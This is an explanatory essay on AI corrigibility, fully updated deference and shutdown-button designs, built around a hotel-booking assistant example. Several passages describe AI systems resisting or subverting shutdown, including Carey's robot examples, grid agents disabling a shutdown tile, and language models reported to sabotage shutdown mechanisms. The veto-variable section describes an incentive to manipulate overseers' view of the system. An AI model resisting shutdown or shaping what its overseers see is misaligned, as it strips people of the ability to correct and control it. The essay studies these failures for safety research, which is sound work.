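If deference ends when learning ends, designing the agent so that it never finishes learning would not necessarily preserve deference. If the assistant had a prior on which no observation could distinguish "cheap" from "central", Alice's attempt to dismiss it would not be evidence about her goal either. The assistant would then have no more reason to respect the attempt than if lightning had tripped the switch. It would act on the average of the two goals, like an agent with one fixed goal.

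In a subtler design, the assistant would believe that Alice's choices reveal little because they are fairly good under every goal she might have. Left alone, she would book the same hotel, worth 6 to her, whether she wanted a cheap one or a central one, so her booking would not show which she wanted. Her choice would still be worth respecting. But there may be another hotel worth 7 under both goals, and the assistant, which is better at searching, could book it without learning which she wants.

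An agent's caution comes from what it expects to learn. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) suggests that people who see safety in an agent's uncertainty about its goal should think instead about its *expected information gain*, which measures how far its probabilities are likely to move as it learns. An agent can be as uncertain as possible about its goal and still have an expected information gain of zero.

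The total information the assistant can gain is limited from the start. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and three equally likely goals contain about 1.58 bits of doubt. When Alice's objection rules out "quiet", the assistant gains 0.58 bits. Learning whether she wants cheap or central gives it the remaining 1 bit, and then it has nothing more to learn about these three goals. michaelcohen adds that the gain shrinks to zero "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who commented on the post, replied that the theorem cited for this shows only that it happens eventually. The speed matters because a machine that needed fifty years to finish learning would leave people fifty years to correct it.

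### What an agent cannot expect of itself

Perhaps the assistant could reason that even after it has seen all the evidence, it will probably be wrong about Alice, and so should let her dismiss it. Probability theory gets in the way. For any goal *G* and any evidence *E* that might arrive,

P(*G*) = Σ P(*E*) × P(*G* given *E*).

If an agent updates correctly, its present probability for a goal equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. It therefore can't expect to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses, and it can't predict which way its later beliefs will be wrong. If the assistant knew that a hundred messages would make it sure that Alice doesn't mind noise, it would already be sure.

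Its designer does not have this restriction. Suppose the assistant knows that half of all users want quiet and half don't mind noise. According to its human model, 80 percent of messages from people who want quiet mention noise, as do 20 percent of messages from people who don't mind it. After one message, its probability for "quiet" will be either 0.8 or 0.2, and before the message it expects that probability to average 0.5.

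The designer has studied real users, who are more polite. She knows that people who want quiet mention noise in only 40 percent of their messages, and people who don't mind in 10 percent. A message therefore mentions noise a quarter of the time, and the designer expects the assistant's probability to be

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

So she can predict that the assistant will, on average, underestimate how many people want quiet. More evidence makes this worse. Suppose Alice wants quiet and sends a hundred messages, forty of which mention noise, and each message counts as independent evidence. The assistant multiplies its odds on "quiet" by four for each message that mentions noise and divides them by four for each of the other sixty, ending up about a trillion to one against quiet. With the designer's figures, the same messages give odds of about thirty trillion to one in favour.

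The designer can coherently believe that the assistant will be almost certain that Alice doesn't mind noise and will be wrong, but the assistant can't coherently believe this about itself. If it accepted the designer's figures, it would use them and reach the right answer. If Alice now tries to dismiss the assistant, she is acting on the belief that it is almost certain and wrong, which the assistant cannot share.

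### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a worked example of such a mistake. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.) A robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the two are equally likely, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. She tells the robot which path to take, and then it chooses. But in one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot believes the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

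The faulty robot is still unsure about θ and still learns about it from the human's orders. But both 2 and 54 are more than 1, so nothing it learns about θ can change its choice.

Carey then lets her order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set out on the risky path. The robot assumes that she gives the best order more than 99 percent of the time and otherwise gives one at random. By its faulty formula, shutting down is never best, so it must interpret the order as a random one and carries on. In the 5 percent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, she loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Because she can never gain more than 2, her average is negative whatever orders she gives.

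If the robot has to obey shutdown orders automatically, she can do better by ordering the safe path and then ordering a shutdown if the robot sets out on the other one. This earns her 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The robot may then try to keep her from giving the shutdown order, which is a problem for designs that rely on an override.

A second example from Carey concerns a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the robot obeys permanently. Suppose the robot perceives a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always does the bad version when it performs this action itself. During the trial, the human repeatedly chooses the good action, and the robot predicts every choice perfectly. After the trial, it does the bad action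 forever. If the good action is shutting down, a robot that passed the test will never obey a shutdown order.

The theorems about deference assume that the robot's posterior over goals is correct, so they do not cover these robots. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for the occasions when everything else has failed, so the button shouldn't depend on a flawless prior, reward formula and list of actions. *Human Control* (2023), a review of ways to make machines accept correction, also concludes that an inaccurate prior can lead an assistance-game agent to ignore instructions meant to correct it.

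### The hard problem of corrigibility

Designers would like the assistant to see itself as they do, as a system that may be flawed. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that reasons as if it were incomplete and as if the people outside it who want to correct it were doing something good. When its calculations favour drastic action, it doubts the calculations and asks. It can even predict what will happen if people correct it, and doubt that prediction too. According to the entry, the doubt it needs "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over".

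An agent with ordinary doubt about its goals averages over the possibilities and takes the action that scores best. According to Arbital, if the agent is powerful enough and its goal depends on facts about its programmers, it can be expected to take them apart to learn those facts fully, then proceed without them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* formalises part of this argument with a 2025 no-go result for agents that simply maximise the average over their beliefs.

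The hope expressed on Arbital is that the right attitude has a simple core. Alice's values are complicated and particular to her, but the idea "my makers may have made mistakes in me that they can see and I cannot" would be the same for a machine built by aliens. A commenter in *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously* suggests that "you are incomplete, you will never be complete" captures much of this attitude, but concedes that every existing attempt to model an agent as lacking information runs into fully updated deference.

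The assistant could doubt its prior by holding a prior over priors. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to a prior on which Alice wants quiet with probability 0.9, and 0.5 to another on which she wants quiet with probability 0.3. These average to 0.6, so the assistant simply has a prior of 0.6 that Alice wants quiet. Further layers of doubt change nothing in principle, since the layers always combine into a single prior.

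The combined prior can still be much better than either of its parts. Suppose the assistant in the example of the polite users gives a 1 percent probability to the designer's figures and 99 percent to its own. Forty mentions of noise in a hundred messages are about 35,000 times more probable if Alice is a polite person who wants quiet than if she is an outspoken one who doesn't mind noise. The assistant therefore ends up about 350 to 1 in favour of quiet, and it avoids a badly wrong conclusion because it had a little doubt about its model of people. This works only if the right figures, or something close to them, are among the possibilities it considers.

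If the right goal is not among the candidates, averaging the others may not help. This worry is a form of Goodhart's law, under which a measure that roughly tracks a goal stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that if it is unsafe to optimise a goal that is not quite right, it is also unsafe to optimise a weighted mixture of such goals, because the mixture is not quite right either. The post grants that the mixture may be closer to the right goal and so may withstand more optimisation before it fails.

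A reader of Arbital asks whether it would help to give most of the prior to goals under which nearly any action is a disaster, with a utility of minus a billion. Such an assistant would act very cautiously for a while. But once its odds of being right reached a trillion to one, the expected loss from being wrong would be a billion divided by a trillion, or 0.001, which is far less than the 10 it assigns to a good hotel.

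**A range of probabilities.** The assistant could keep both human models without weighing them against each other. After the hundred messages, it concludes from one that Alice wants quiet and from the other that she doesn't mind. Booking to suit either conclusion is worth 10 if that conclusion is right and −10 if it is wrong, while letting her decide is worth 6 either way. If the assistant judges options by their worst case, it lets her decide, however many more messages it reads.

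Averaging does not remove this doubt, but the assistant keeps it only by ignoring how much better one model predicted the messages. If it always ignored such evidence, it could not learn anything about people. Its doubt also covers only the models on the list. If every one of them gives zero probability to staying near the sister, the whole range does too. If the assistant found a compromise hotel worth 7 under both models, it would book that hotel instead of deferring.

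**Expecting to misreason.** Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* says that your present probabilities should match the average of those you expect to have later. Philosophers have long known that it has exceptions. For example, a drinker may know that two glasses of wine will make her feel fit to drive. She can coherently expect to be wrong in a known direction because she doesn't trust the process that will change her mind. It is sensible for her to give her keys to a friend before the first glass.

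An agent can do the same. If the assistant learns on Monday that long conversations make it too sure of itself, it has a coherent reason to bind itself against its own later judgment, and it can arrange for Alice's dismissal to take effect automatically on Thursday. Learning more on Tuesday and Wednesday would not remove that reason, but the assistant's judgment on Monday does have to be sound.

Doubt about one's present judgment is harder. Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning *higher-order evidence*. In a common example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then notices that she is flying high enough that lack of oxygen could be impairing her arithmetic without her feeling it. Many philosophers think she should become less confident, although nothing about the fuel has changed. Others answer that if her arithmetic was right,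 the figures still support her conclusion just as strongly.

An assistant can apply the first view in practice. Suppose it is 95 percent sure which hotel Alice wants, and a right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one −10. It then values booking at 9, more than the 6 she would achieve alone. It then sees the records of a thousand assistants of the same design that had finished learning and were 95 percent sure, but whose principals objected. Only 60 percent of them were right. If it adopts that figure, it values booking at only 2, less than the 6 Alice would achieve alone, so it accepts dismissal. Learning more by the same methods would not remove this doubt, because the assistants in the records had already learned all they could.

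Such a record seems the most promising of these ideas, since it gives a coherent agent a reason to expect that it would do worse than its principal even after updating. But the 60 percent is an ordinary probability that depends on the records. Somebody must have found out what a thousand principals really wanted, and the assistant's prior must treat those cases as relevant to its own. If the assistant notices that all the errors happened late at night and Alice objected at noon, it may go back to 95 percent. It may be right, or the pattern may be an accident.

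In **Death in Damascus**, a puzzle from decision theory, a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death predicts people's decisions very well and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. Any decision he makes is evidence that he should have made the other one.

An assistant might similarly believe that whichever hotel it decides on, the quiet one or the cheap one, there is a 90 percent chance that Alice wants the other. With the same values as before, either booking is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and letting her decide is worth 6. What the assistant does may depend on its decision theory. If it treats its own decision as evidence, it defers at once. If it considers only what each act would cause, the cheap hotel looks worth 8 while it leans towards the quiet one, and the quiet hotel looks worth 8 once it leans towards the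 cheap one. Deferring is still its only stable choice, because once it has settled on deferring, it has no reason to favour either hotel, and each is worth 0 on average.

This comes close to the attitude that Arbital describes, but it is hard to see why an honest learner would keep the belief. If Alice liked a few of the assistant's bookings, it should conclude that its decisions are not so unlucky. A designer could fix the belief so that no evidence would change it, but then the assistant would defer because of a rule written as a probability.

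### What the two sides dispute

Russell thinks that MIRI's argument misunderstands his proposal. He says a machine could be certain of a terrible goal only if someone gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to every other goal, which nobody should do. He expects a machine with a broad prior to be cautious, ask permission and gradually converge on what people want. Yudkowsky replies that under any learning rule anyone can now state, the machine's average goal will still be far from human values when further evidence is no longer worth collecting. Astral Codex Ten concludes that their real disagreement is about whether a machine can end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

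Shah agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger but doesn't find fully updated deference a compelling way to express it. In his comments on michaelcohen's post, he gives two other reasons for doubting that uncertainty would make a superintelligent machine safe. It is hard to write down a set of possible goals that is sure to include the true one. It is also hard to say how probable each observation would be under each goal, and no fact about the world settles this. If both difficulties disappeared, he would be content for the machine to maximise expected utility, even though it would resist shutdown and so be "aligned but not corrigible".

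Some people go further and think that deference should end once an agent really knows what its principal wants. But an agent can apply this rule only by stopping when it is sure, and the assistant with the wrong human model was sure at odds of a trillion to one. Still, nobody wants an assistant that asks for approval before every trivial step, or one that lets a confused principal ruin her own plans when it understands them perfectly. It may also be impossible for a rational agent to accept correction forever, whatever it has learned.

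A careful agent might notice that its list of possible goals is missing the right one. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.001 to Alice's goal not being on its list. She then cancels a booking that would be excellent under every goal on the list. She would do that by mistake 1 percent of the time if her goal were on the list, and half the time if it were not. Each such cancellation multiplies the odds that her goal is missing by 50, so three of them raise the odds to about 125 to 1. The assistant is then almost certain that it doesn't know what she wants, and until it thinks of new candidates, it can hardly do better than let her choose.

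This is a good reason to include such a possibility in the prior. But somebody still has to supply the 1 percent and the half, and some errors produce no surprises. Carey's robot, for example, confuses two actions but still predicts everything the human does. When the assistant looks for new goals, it also needs a rule for generating and judging them, and that rule could be wrong too. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* observes that aliens would use the same rules of probability as we do but a different rule for inferring goals from behaviour. An agent would resist changes to that rule, just as an agent with a fixed goal resists changes to the goal.

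Russell argues that looking for a rule for learning human values does more than move the difficulty. If someone asks you to guess the square root of a trillion-digit number in your head, and you write down a method for computing it and prove it correct, you have made real progress. Yudkowsky accepts that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of human values. But we can prove a square root method correct because we can say exactly what a square root is, and nobody has said as exactly what it means for a rule to get Alice's goal right. Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect rule would produce a machine that deserved to run things, not one that would let its makers correct a missing line of code.

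They also differ about small errors. Russell argues that if maximising a machine's slightly wrong goal gives people 99.9 percent of what the true goal would have given them, they are still far better off than if they had acted alone. That is true, but an error that affects very few options can still do great harm. Suppose the assistant values 999 of a thousand hotels correctly, the best of them at 10, but values the last one, a building site worth −50, at 12. It will book the building site even though it is right about 99.9 percent of the hotels.

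Russell and Yudkowsky agree that doubt alone does not repair a wrong prior. Russell says the prior must not rule out the truth, and Yudkowsky's argument starts from a prior that does rule it out, or from a learning rule that updates incorrectly on the evidence. They disagree about how likely such errors are and how bad they would be. Laidlaw and colleagues could find and replace bad models of human behavior because they had recordings of real Minecraft players. Designers may be able to keep doing this as machines become more capable, but machines already running on a faulty model would have to accept the replacement, and their doubt about the goal does not guarantee that they will.

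## Can an agent be made to defer without relying on doubt?

If doubt does not guarantee that an agent will accept correction, a designer can make accepting correction part of what the agent aims at. Alice's assistant would then stop when she dismisses it, even if it were certain which hotel she wants. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues listed what such an agent should do. In the paraphrase that Aran Nayebi gives in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the agent should:

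- shut down when someone presses the shutdown button;
- never try to stop people from pressing it;
- never try to get it pressed;
- make sure that any agents it creates also accept shutdown;
- otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Making an agent defer is difficult because a preference between running and being off gives it a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, either by stopping people from pressing it or by pressing it itself.

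### Utility indifference

In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed balancing the two exactly through *utility indifference*, which gives the agent the same utility for shutting down as it expected to get by carrying on. If the assistant expects its booking to be worth 10, and dismissal would otherwise be worth 0, the designer adds 10 to its score whenever Alice dismisses it. Its expected score is then 10 however likely she is to dismiss it, so it gains nothing by hiding the button or provoking her into pressing it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) calls this kind of indifference the key to corrigibility.

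But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the button working either. Suppose Alice's dismissals arrive through a notification service, and the assistant could save effort worth 0.5 by turning the service off. It expects 10.5 if it does so and 10 if it doesn't, so it does. If the service broke by itself, the assistant would not put even 0.1 worth of effort into repairing it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes two other known flaws. The agent's compensation depends on what it expected, so it has a reason to inflate its expectations. If an assistant convinced itself just before Alice dismissed it that it was about to find a hotel worth 100, it would get 100. The proposal also does nothing to ensure that any new agents the agent creates will accept shutdown.

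### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own method takes an existing goal and builds a version of it that accepts correction, in four steps.

1. The designer rewards each action at once with all the future value that the original goal expects from it, and the agent cares only about its next reward. It no longer needs to survive in order to earn later rewards. But actions that protect the old goal still score well, because their future value is high.
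2. The designer lets the agent reject any update to its goal for free. Spending effort on blocking updates is now a waste.
3. The designer bases the reward on what the action would be worth if the agent rejected updates, whether or not it does reject them. Rejecting them now gains it nothing.
4. The designer adds a small bonus, δ, to every action that leaves the agent open to updates.

Suppose Alice is going to dismiss the assistant. A completed booking is worth 10 under its original goal, and blocking her message costs 1.

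| What the assistant does | Original goal | Transformed goal, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Books and ignores dismissal | 10 | 10 |
| Books and accepts dismissal | 0 | 10.5 |
| Blocks her message, would have ignored it | 9 | 9 |
| Blocks her message, would have accepted it | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed assistant accepts dismissal. It has no reason to provoke dismissal, because it gets the bonus for being open to it even if Alice never sends the message. It also can't gain by inflating its own expectations, because the designer can give the bonus after the assistant has chosen an action but before the assistant carries it out.

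Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't value its own preservation for its own sake. Until a correction arrives, the transformed agent also serves the original goal as well as the original agent would. The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal. An extension covers agents that the agent creates, but the designer must know in advance which actions would create uncorrectable ones. Hudson warns that an agent facing a heavy penalty for those actions may look for loopholes in the list of penalized actions.

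The theorem defines corrigibility narrowly: the agent never picks an action because the action avoids an update. The agent may still pick an action that blocks updates if it is useful for some other reason. For example, if turning off the notification service saves 0.5, the transformed assistant scores 11 by turning it off and 10.5 by leaving it on. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the method does not strictly discourage blocking updates when this doesn't lower the agent's score, and advises designers to make sure that disrupting the channel does lower it.

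Hudson ran two tests in which small neural networks were trained on grid puzzles. In the first, the agent earned a reward for reaching a square, but had to cross two tiles that each had a 90 percent chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile's signal counted as proper and the other's as improper. The agent could disable either tile by pushing a button, and it could also refuse the proper signal. Hudson wanted it to disable the tile that sent the improper signal and accept the proper one.

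Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown 89 percent of the time when both tiles were active at the start and 92 percent when only the proper one was, about as often as the signal came. Four other designs accepted shutdown less than 10 percent of the time. One of them, which could not refuse the proper signal, learned to disable the proper tile in 63 percent of runs in the first setting and 80 percent in the second. Carey's argument about automatic overrides predicts this kind of evasion.

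In the second puzzle, the agent earned rewards for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. If it picked an unripe fruit under supervision, it usually got a signal to switch to a policy that left unripe fruit alone. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted updates 98 percent of the time, while an unmodified agent accepted them 5 percent of the time. An agent that could not refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit. An agent that received a large reward for each update accepted nearly as many as the transformed agent, but it often ignored a ripe fruit beside it and went looking for a supervised one. Hudson calls the results preliminary, and the experiments did not include language models.

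The transformed assistant still has to recognise a correction that comes through "proper channels", which the designer may define as broadly or narrowly as she likes. If Alice's phone is a proper channel, a thief who steals it can correct the assistant. The assistant gains nothing by talking Alice out of dismissing it, since its score is already calculated as if it would ignore her. But it could have other reasons to mislead her. For example, if its original goal rewards expensive bookings, it could benefit from making her think the cheap hotels are full so that she pays more.

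### Putting deference first

A simpler idea is to make compliance worth much more than the task. Suppose complying with a dismissal is worth 100 and each booking is worth 10. The assistant will give up one booking to comply, but if it has eleven left to make, ignoring Alice is worth 110. Benavoli and colleagues point out that any fixed bonus eventually fails this way as tasks add up. An infinite bonus also fails, because adding it makes a hotel worth 10 and a hotel worth 4 both worth infinity, so the assistant can't choose between them.

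Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* utility, which compares options by compliance first and uses the task only to break ties. The compliance score must depend on Alice's order, so that being off scores 1 if she has said "stop" and 0 if she has said "continue". They advise designers to build in the compliance score and have the agent learn only the task preferences from data. If the agent learned compliance from data that did not record which order was in force, it would learn only whether people usually want it on or off.

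Telling an agent that deference takes priority is not enough to make it defer. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and told them they would be shut down partway through. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what a user writes.

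Absolute priorities also let very small risks outweigh everything ranked below them. If "do not kill" comes first, a robot may refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone. Benavoli and colleagues think "shut down when told" is easier, because the order is clear and other safeguards can handle the consequences, as a human pilot does when an autopilot switches off. But suppose using one booking site rather than another makes Alice's dismissal one in a billion more likely to get lost. An assistant that puts the probability of complying strictly first must use the other site, even if it lists only terrible hotels.

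Nayebi avoids infinities by limiting how much the task can be worth. His agent adds up five scores with different weights:

- *deference*, which is +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off;
- *switch access*, which falls if the agent changes the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing;
- *truthfulness*, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
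- *caution*, which falls if the agent removes future options;
- the task itself.

Suppose task results range from −10 to 10, and the mildest irreversible step reduces the caution score by half a point. Weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting instead of acting gains 2 × 73 = 146. Acting could gain at most 84 for truthfulness, 41 for caution and 20 for the task, or 145 in total, so the agent waits.

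Nayebi proves that in a single round this agent always waits, whatever each side knows. Always waiting can be worse for the person than following a more flexible rule. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, for example, if the assistant can't tell the user which code it has, it serves her better by running legacy code without asking.

Unlike the indifferent assistant, Nayebi's agent has a direct reason not to turn off the notification service. But the switch score falls for a change in either direction, so the agent would also lose points for repairing a switch that something else had broken.

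Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step over many rounds. The limit is proportional to the errors in the agent's learned scores and planning, and it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, fifty rounds multiply the limit by about 1,700, so the errors would have to be tiny for it to be informative. The paper reports no experiments.

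The game has one human and one switch, so the agent never has to work out whom to obey. Manipulation is harder to exclude. The truthfulness score catches false statements, and Nayebi relies on the caution score to catch true statements that mislead people towards irreversible results. Both scores may miss an assistant that steers Alice's decision by telling her the conference hotel has the best reviews without mentioning the bar, because everything it says is true and the booking may be reversible.

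### Options that nobody ranks

Benavoli and colleagues show how forcing a principal to rank options they cannot compare can weaken deference. If Alice cannot compare the bar hotel with the quiet one but has to pick, she may choose differently on different days. The assistant will mistake this for carelessness and, if it is certain of its own estimate of what she wants, stop deferring to her. Letting her answer "I can't compare these" prevents this mistake.

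Elliott Thornley instead leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it does not rank a longer run against an earlier shutdown. Hudson describes a version in which the agent chooses as though its actions could not affect how long it runs. Hudson objects that very unlikely cases can then dominate the agent's choices. For example, an assistant that Alice will almost certainly dismiss today might spend the day preparing for the remote possibility of working for her all year.

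### Correction as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, want to build models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Such an assistant books a hotel because doing what Alice asks is part of being under her control. It would also have a reason, which the designs above do not provide, to repair the notification service and to warn her about its own faults.

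In *0. CAST*, Harms argues that training a model to accept correction as one desirable property among many is probably a bad idea. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which restates his argument for a wider audience, warns that corrigibility fails in an AI that also has goals that conflict with it. Nayebi's weights are meant to stop other goals from ever outweighing deference, but this works only if the agent ends up with the right weights, which a model with a single goal doesn't need.

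According to the same restatement, the concept is simple enough for ordinary training methods to teach. This is still a conjecture. Harms said in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, that essentially nobody had tested the idea with benchmarks, training runs or anything else.

This design also requires the agent to understand the most about its principals: who they are, what gives them more control, and which ways of influencing them would be manipulation. When Alice asks about hotels, almost anything the assistant says will affect her choice, including which hotel it lists first and whether it mentions who will be in the bar. To empower her, the assistant needs to know which influences help her decide for herself, and that depends partly on what she cares about.

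An agent with a mistaken idea of control could also resist having it corrected. Suppose training leaves the assistant believing that Alice has more control the more hotels it shows her. If she tries to change this belief, it may object that she is about to reduce her own control. This is the problem of fully updated deference applied to the meaning of "control". Supporters of the proposal hope that an agent with a nearly correct idea of control would still accept enough correction for people to fix the rest. This seems plausible for many mistakes, but not for those that make the agent resist correction.

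### The veto variable

An agent might manipulate its overseers even if its goal is to help people. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that thinks being overruled would neither teach it anything nor correct any of its mistakes. Clark calls its goal *settled*. If *X* is what the agent would achieve without interference, *v* is the probability that someone overrules it and *L* is the expected loss if they do, it expects to achieve

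*X* − *vL*.

If a hotel is worth 10 and there is a 20 percent chance that Alice intervenes, causing a loss of 10, the assistant's expected payoff is 8. Anything that makes her less likely to intervene raises that payoff. If the assistant's goal is her welfare, it has no reason to get rid of her, but it may have a reason to control what she sees.

The incentive to manipulate overseers can be stronger when a few people oversee a system that serves many. Suppose a system aims at the total welfare of humanity, and manipulating its overseers harms only them. Clark assumes 20,000 overseers in a population of 8.1 billion, or about 2.5 per million. Concern for welfare then deters the system only if manipulation would gain less than about 2.5 millionths of everything its goal could achieve. If 200 people oversee a system that serves 10,000 people, including themselves, the threshold is up to 2 percent.

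These figures depend on strong simplifying assumptions, including that what the system could achieve is worth as much as the whole population's present welfare. If everyone is worse off when nobody can really hold the system to account, the harm is no longer limited to the few overseers. Manipulating the whole public would also do much more harm by the system's own standard. Clark claims only that the incentive exists, because whether an agent acts on it depends on its chances of success and of being caught. Whether today's systems hold settled goals is disputed.

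Clark also distinguishes *trust* from *capture*. Alice trusts the assistant if she leaves the button alone because she has an accurate picture of what it does, and is captured if she leaves it alone because the assistant has arranged what she sees. The test is whether the assistant would lose anything if her picture of its conduct were made accurate. Her behaviour alone does not distinguish trust from capture, since she never presses the button in either case. If the assistant's work becomes too complicated for her to judge, she can no longer trust it in this sense.

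### What the agent still has to know

An agent needs to know much less about Alice to accept shutdown than to choose her hotel. It must recognise the shutdown signal and know who may send it. Designers can test this in advance because they can check who sent the signal, but they cannot look up what Alice really wants. If several people may send the signal and they disagree, the agent needs further rules.

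Accepting a new goal requires more interpretation. If Alice writes "cheaper, please", she may be rejecting one hotel or correcting the assistant's whole idea of what she values. Avoiding manipulation is harder still, because the assistant has to judge what she would decide if she were well informed, which is close to the question these designs were supposed to avoid.

### Obeying the wrong order

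Critics object that such an agent also defers to a principal who is mistaken or means harm. Clark notes that an agent whose final goal is obedience inherits the errors of the people it obeys. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still do more harm than good. To guarantee that his own agent does no net harm in that round, he assumes that shutdown is not itself harmful on average and that the human refuses every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, a condition the toddler in the self-driving car would not meet.

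Defenders such as Hudson reply that a correctable agent at least lets people fix their mistakes, so they don't have to get the goal right at the first attempt. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* defends the approach as a way to gain time while AI poses an acute risk, and leaves open whether it makes sense in the long term.

This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice in time. If Alice cancels the wrong booking, she can usually make another. But Hudson concedes that an agent may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it, that people who do not understand its work may not know what correction to send, and that a society may come to depend so heavily on AI systems that shutting them down would be worse than leaving them on.

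The answer is much weaker for a principal who means harm, because he will not want to correct the result. The damage he can do depends largely on whether the agent accepts only shutdown or obeys every order. A thief with Alice's phone can spoil her trip if all he can do is stop the assistant, but he can empty her bank account if it does whatever he says.

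## How should the agent choose when the doubt cannot be removed?

An assistant that lets Alice dismiss it still has to book something if she says nothing. Suppose she is on a plane, the last rooms will go within the hour, and the assistant can learn nothing more before it books. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she wants quiet and a 20 percent chance that she wants to save money. So far the assistant has averaged over her possible goals, but there are other reasonable ways to choose, and they give different answers even when there are only three hotels.

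### Three rules for one booking

The quiet hotel and the cheap hotel are again each worth 10 to Alice if they suit her goal and −10 if they don't, and the middling hotel is worth 4 either way.

| Booking | Expected utility | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hotel | 6 | −10 | 20 |
| Cheap hotel | −6 | −10 | 20 |
| Middling hotel | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The *regret* of a booking is how far its value falls short of the best booking for the goal Alice turns out to have. If she wants to save money, the quiet hotel is worth −10 and the cheap one is worth 10, so booking the quiet one has a regret of 20. Regret can also be used for agents that plan over many steps. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) considers an agent that may face any of several decision problems, possibly with different rewards, and defines the best policy as the one whose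 largest regret across those problems is smallest.

An assistant that maximizes expected utility books the quiet hotel. An assistant that picks the best worst case or minimizes its largest regret books the middling one. It would do so even if it were 99.9 percent sure that Alice wanted quiet, because neither of these two rules uses the probabilities. Ignoring the probabilities is good if they are worthless, but they usually contain some information.

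The two cautious rules can also disagree with each other. Suppose only two hotels are left. One is worth 10 if Alice wants quiet and −1 if she wants to save money, and the other is worth 0 either way. If the assistant goes by the worst case, it picks the second hotel and gives up a possible 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If it goes by regret, it picks the first, which seems more sensible.

But minimizing the largest regret also has an odd result: adding an option that the assistant rejects can change its choice between the others, even when their values stay the same. Suppose hotel A is worth 5 under "quiet" and 0 under "cheap", and hotel B is worth 0 and 4. Their largest regrets are 4 and 5, so the assistant books A. Then a hostel appears in the list, worth −10 under "quiet" and 8 under "cheap". A's largest regret rises to 8, B's stays at 5, and the hostel's is 15, so the assistant now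 books B.

### The problem of scale

All these calculations assume that 10 points under "quiet" matter as much as 10 points under "cheap". Suppose the assistant multiplies every utility under "cheap" by three.

| Booking | Worth if Alice wants quiet | Worth if Alice wants cheap | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet hotel | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Cheap hotel | −10 | +30 | −2 |
| Middling hotel | +4 | +12 | 5.6 |

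An Alice who wants to save money would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles. But the assistant's best booking has changed from the quiet hotel to the middling one, because the multiplier is now above about 1.7. Above about 9.3, the assistant books the cheap hotel, although it still thinks she probably wants quiet.

The cautious rules have the same problem. With a multiplier of 4, the middling hotel's largest regret is 24 and the cheap hotel's is 20, so the assistant that minimizes regret books the cheap one. The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale's zero is set. If the assistant adds 15 to everything under "cheap", again without changing any preference, the quiet hotel's worst case becomes 5, which is better than the middling hotel's 4. Adding a constant doesn't change what the other two rules choose.

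Alice's behaviour cannot settle the matter, because each column describes a different possible Alice. The real Alice has only one of the two goals, so she never weighs a gain under one against a gain under the other. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare a benefit to one person with a benefit to another.

The problem does not arise if the assistant is only unsure of Alice's circumstances. Perhaps she has one settled goal, but the assistant doesn't know whether her employer will pay. Before she finds out, she can choose between a hotel that would be better if her employer pays and one that would be better if she pays. Such choices put both cases on a single scale.

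Alice's mistakes can also give the assistant a common scale, but only if it assumes that she would be equally careless under either goal. If she never slips when comparing prices, the noisy-choice model implies that price matters a great deal to her. But prices are also easier to compare than noise levels, which could explain her accuracy.

A common remedy is to *normalise* the goals, for instance by scoring the worst available option 0 and the best 1 under each goal. This cancels the multiplier, so the assistant chooses the quiet hotel again. But it also assumes that the same amount is at stake under every goal, which may be false. One possible Alice might lose the sleep she needs before a job interview, while the other would save the price of a lunch.

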